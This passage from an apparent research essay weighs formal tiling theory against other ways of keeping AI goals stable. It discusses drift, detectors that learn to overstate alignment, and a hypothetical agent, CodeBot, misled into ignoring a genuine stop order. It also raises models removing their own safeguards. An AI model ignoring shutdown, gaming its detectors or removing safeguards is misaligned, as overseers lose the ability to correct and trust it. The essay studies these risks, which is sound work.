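A trained network has no utility function that anyone can isolate, so a theorem that assumes one may never apply to it. The inconsistent preferences that Ajayi and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 make this objection hard to dismiss. The objection is weaker against the redirected work, because tiling can concern any set of properties and a logical inductor doesn't need a utility function. But someone still has to define the property exactly, and "refuses to write malware" has no exact definition.

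Some people think the formal researchers also chose an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. CodeBot can't rewrite its own training algorithm. If people keep that algorithm fixed, a theory of learning under a fixed algorithm might be enough, even if the Löbian obstacle remains unsolved. Demski replies that the algorithm a network has learned might contain an agent with its own views about self-improvement, and that nobody can rule this out without understanding the algorithm. This reply seems right in principle, but it is at least as strong a reason to study what networks contain as to study tiling.

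A system can keep its goal and still behave badly if new evidence misleads it. Suppose CodeBot still aims to protect its customers, but an attacker convinces it that criminals have taken over the developer's accounts. It may then ignore a genuine order to stop, which would look to the developer exactly like a changed goal. Any learner that is open to new evidence could probably be misled in a similar way, so no theorem can guarantee that a system will behave well whatever it observes.

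Evidence about the world can't alter a formal agent's utility function if designers wrote that function into the code. Facts and values may be much more entangled in a trained network, as they are in people. Someone who discovers that an admired teacher was a murderer may abandon some of the values the teacher taught.

But the objection rules out only a guarantee against all possible evidence. It might still be possible to prove a limit on how often a learner goes wrong when its evidence comes from a specified source. A theorem might also show that the system will stop and ask for help when its picture of the world changes drastically. The designers would have to set that trigger carefully, or CodeBot would stop whenever it learned something surprising.

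### Whether drift is a separate problem

If drift is only the ordinary result of training on a bad objective, a theory of self-trust is the wrong remedy. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the opposite possibility, that repeated modification tends to make an aligned system misaligned even when developers keep selecting against misalignment with fixed, imperfect detectors. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in the pot is a very specific arrangement, so random motion spreads the heat out.

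They also give the main reason to doubt the comparison, which is that undetectable misalignment is a specific arrangement too. Random changes would favour it only if a system had many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. They knew of no test of whether this is true.

In one simulation of 10,000 agents, selection removed those that drifted quickly, so drift slowed. Alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If it fell by 5 points between the 10th step and the 100th, for instance, it would fall by about another 5 between the 100th and the 1,000th. However, with a different starting mix of agents, much more misalignment built up before drift slowed.

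A second model simulated gradient descent with four parameters. The detector gradually learned to overstate alignment, and misalignment grew undetected. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real network might have such a penalty if the detector relied on representations that the network also needed for its tasks.

Their small fine-tuning experiment was inconclusive. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out either inaccurate or unproblematic.

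A commenter on their essay made the more basic point that if developers reward a system only for completing tasks and it becomes misaligned, they have trained it on the wrong goal and got what they trained for. Composer's avoidance of risky edits and the weakening of CodeBot's refusals both fit this description. For weight updates, this is the most persuasive objection to reviving the formal work, because correcting the reward would help sooner than any theorem.

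It is less persuasive for text memory, because the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied became less safe without any change to its weights. The formal questions about trust between an agent's earlier and later versions are most relevant here.

### Readable memory as an alternative

The same money could instead fund work to keep what systems learn readable. If systems store most of what they learn as text, developers can reverse much of the change that the theorems were meant to control. Frequent re-testing would catch some of what reviewers miss.

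Early spending may matter more here, because companies will build tools around whichever kind of memory they adopt first. Once engineers depend on readable notes for debugging and for sharing lessons between agents, they would switch to opaque memory only if it offered a large advantage.

This is probably the better investment for systems like today's coding assistants, but text may not be able to hold everything a system needs to learn. Some researchers think open-ended learning is impossible without changes to the weights. Thousands of agents could also write notes faster than people can review them.

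### What cheap proofs change

MIRI gave up on the formal work in 2024 because it expected results to come too slowly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a single day. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes some of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The formal proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

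Mathematicians had agreed long before on what would count as solving these problems, which Aaronson called "crisply-stated". By contrast, nobody can yet state "CodeBot's next version deserves trust" precisely enough for a theorem prover to work on it. Once Demski and colleagues had chosen their definitions for the UDT 1.1 result, the proof took a few lines, but they were still dissatisfied with the result, which a faster prover would only have given them sooner.

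In mathematics, finding the right definitions is often harder than proving the theorems. Bessis (2026) writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the theorem he ranks as his second-best result needed only a few pages once the preliminaries were right. MIRI noted in its 2020 update that research can stall because people look at a problem in the wrong way or have no simple formalism for testing an intuition. Demski thinks new tiling theorems need new ideas, and tells applicants that their suitability is roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

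That product suggests that easier proofs would most help people with good ideas but little mathematical skill. A philosopher with good ideas about trust but little mathematics used to struggle to produce or check a proof, and AI can now supply much of the missing skill. It helps much less when a strong mathematician has no idea which assumptions matter. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that mathematics might become "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out.

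A researcher could propose a definition of trust and quickly find out whether it leads to a useful theorem, a trivial one or a counterexample. Counterexamples would be valuable too. One of OpenAI's October results solved a problem in quantum computing, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. A similar surprise about tiling could give funders their first clear reason to close a line of work.

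Easily produced proofs help less with deconfusion than with guarantees. To rely on a guarantee, people have to understand the theorem's statement and assumptions, but they can leave checking the proof to software. To become less confused, they also have to understand why the theorem is true. Aaronson reported that almost no one had yet understood the October proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. A million-line tiling proof might certify a design without helping anyone understand much about trust.

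AI systems may become good at proposing definitions too. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions but can't decide what matters to them, so choosing the questions becomes a central part of mathematicians' work. He is writing about the value of mathematics, which a community can largely settle for itself. But everyone could agree on a definition of goal stability and still be wrong, if a system that met it went on to do what people had wanted to prevent. People should be especially careful about adopting a definition of trustworthiness from the system they are deciding whether to trust.

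The same progress also shortens the time available. If AI speeds up theoretical research and AI development equally, the theorists get no closer to finishing before their deadline. They benefit only if proofs were the main obstacle, and the evidence suggests that definitions were a bigger one. Easier proofs therefore justify reconsidering MIRI's 2024 decision, but they don't show that it was wrong. A sensible funder would pay a few people for a year to write precise problem statements, and would ask them beforehand what a laboratory would do differently if each theorem were true.

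### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides expect different things from systems that people can already study, or soon will.

| Question | Would favour formal research | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Would capable systems remove their own safeguards? | Models with real control over their notes or training data remove safeguards even after the effects are explained | Models keep the safeguards through many versions and also accept authorised changes |
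| Does drift continue under a good objective? | Protected behaviours keep changing over hundreds of updates after people correct the reward | The changes stop once people correct the reward |
| Do networks have goals definite enough for a theorem? | Researchers find an internal structure that predicts choices in new situations and persists through updates | Fitted preferences keep failing to predict conduct |
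| Can people keep up with what systems learn? | Most learning moves into weights or opaque memory | Text carries most of the learning, and reviewers catch harmful notes that testers plant |
| Can researchers find the right definitions? | A precise statement leads to a theorem whose assumptions a laboratory can check | A year with good provers yields only trivial theorems or assumptions that no one can check |

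A developer could test the question about objectives soonest. The developer would train two copies of a small model through several hundred updates, one on users' ratings and the other on a reward that reviewers had corrected, and run the same behavioural tests on both throughout. If only the first copy drifted, goal-stability funding should go mainly to better rewards. If both drifted, correcting the reward would not be enough, and the case for a theory of repeated change would be much stronger.
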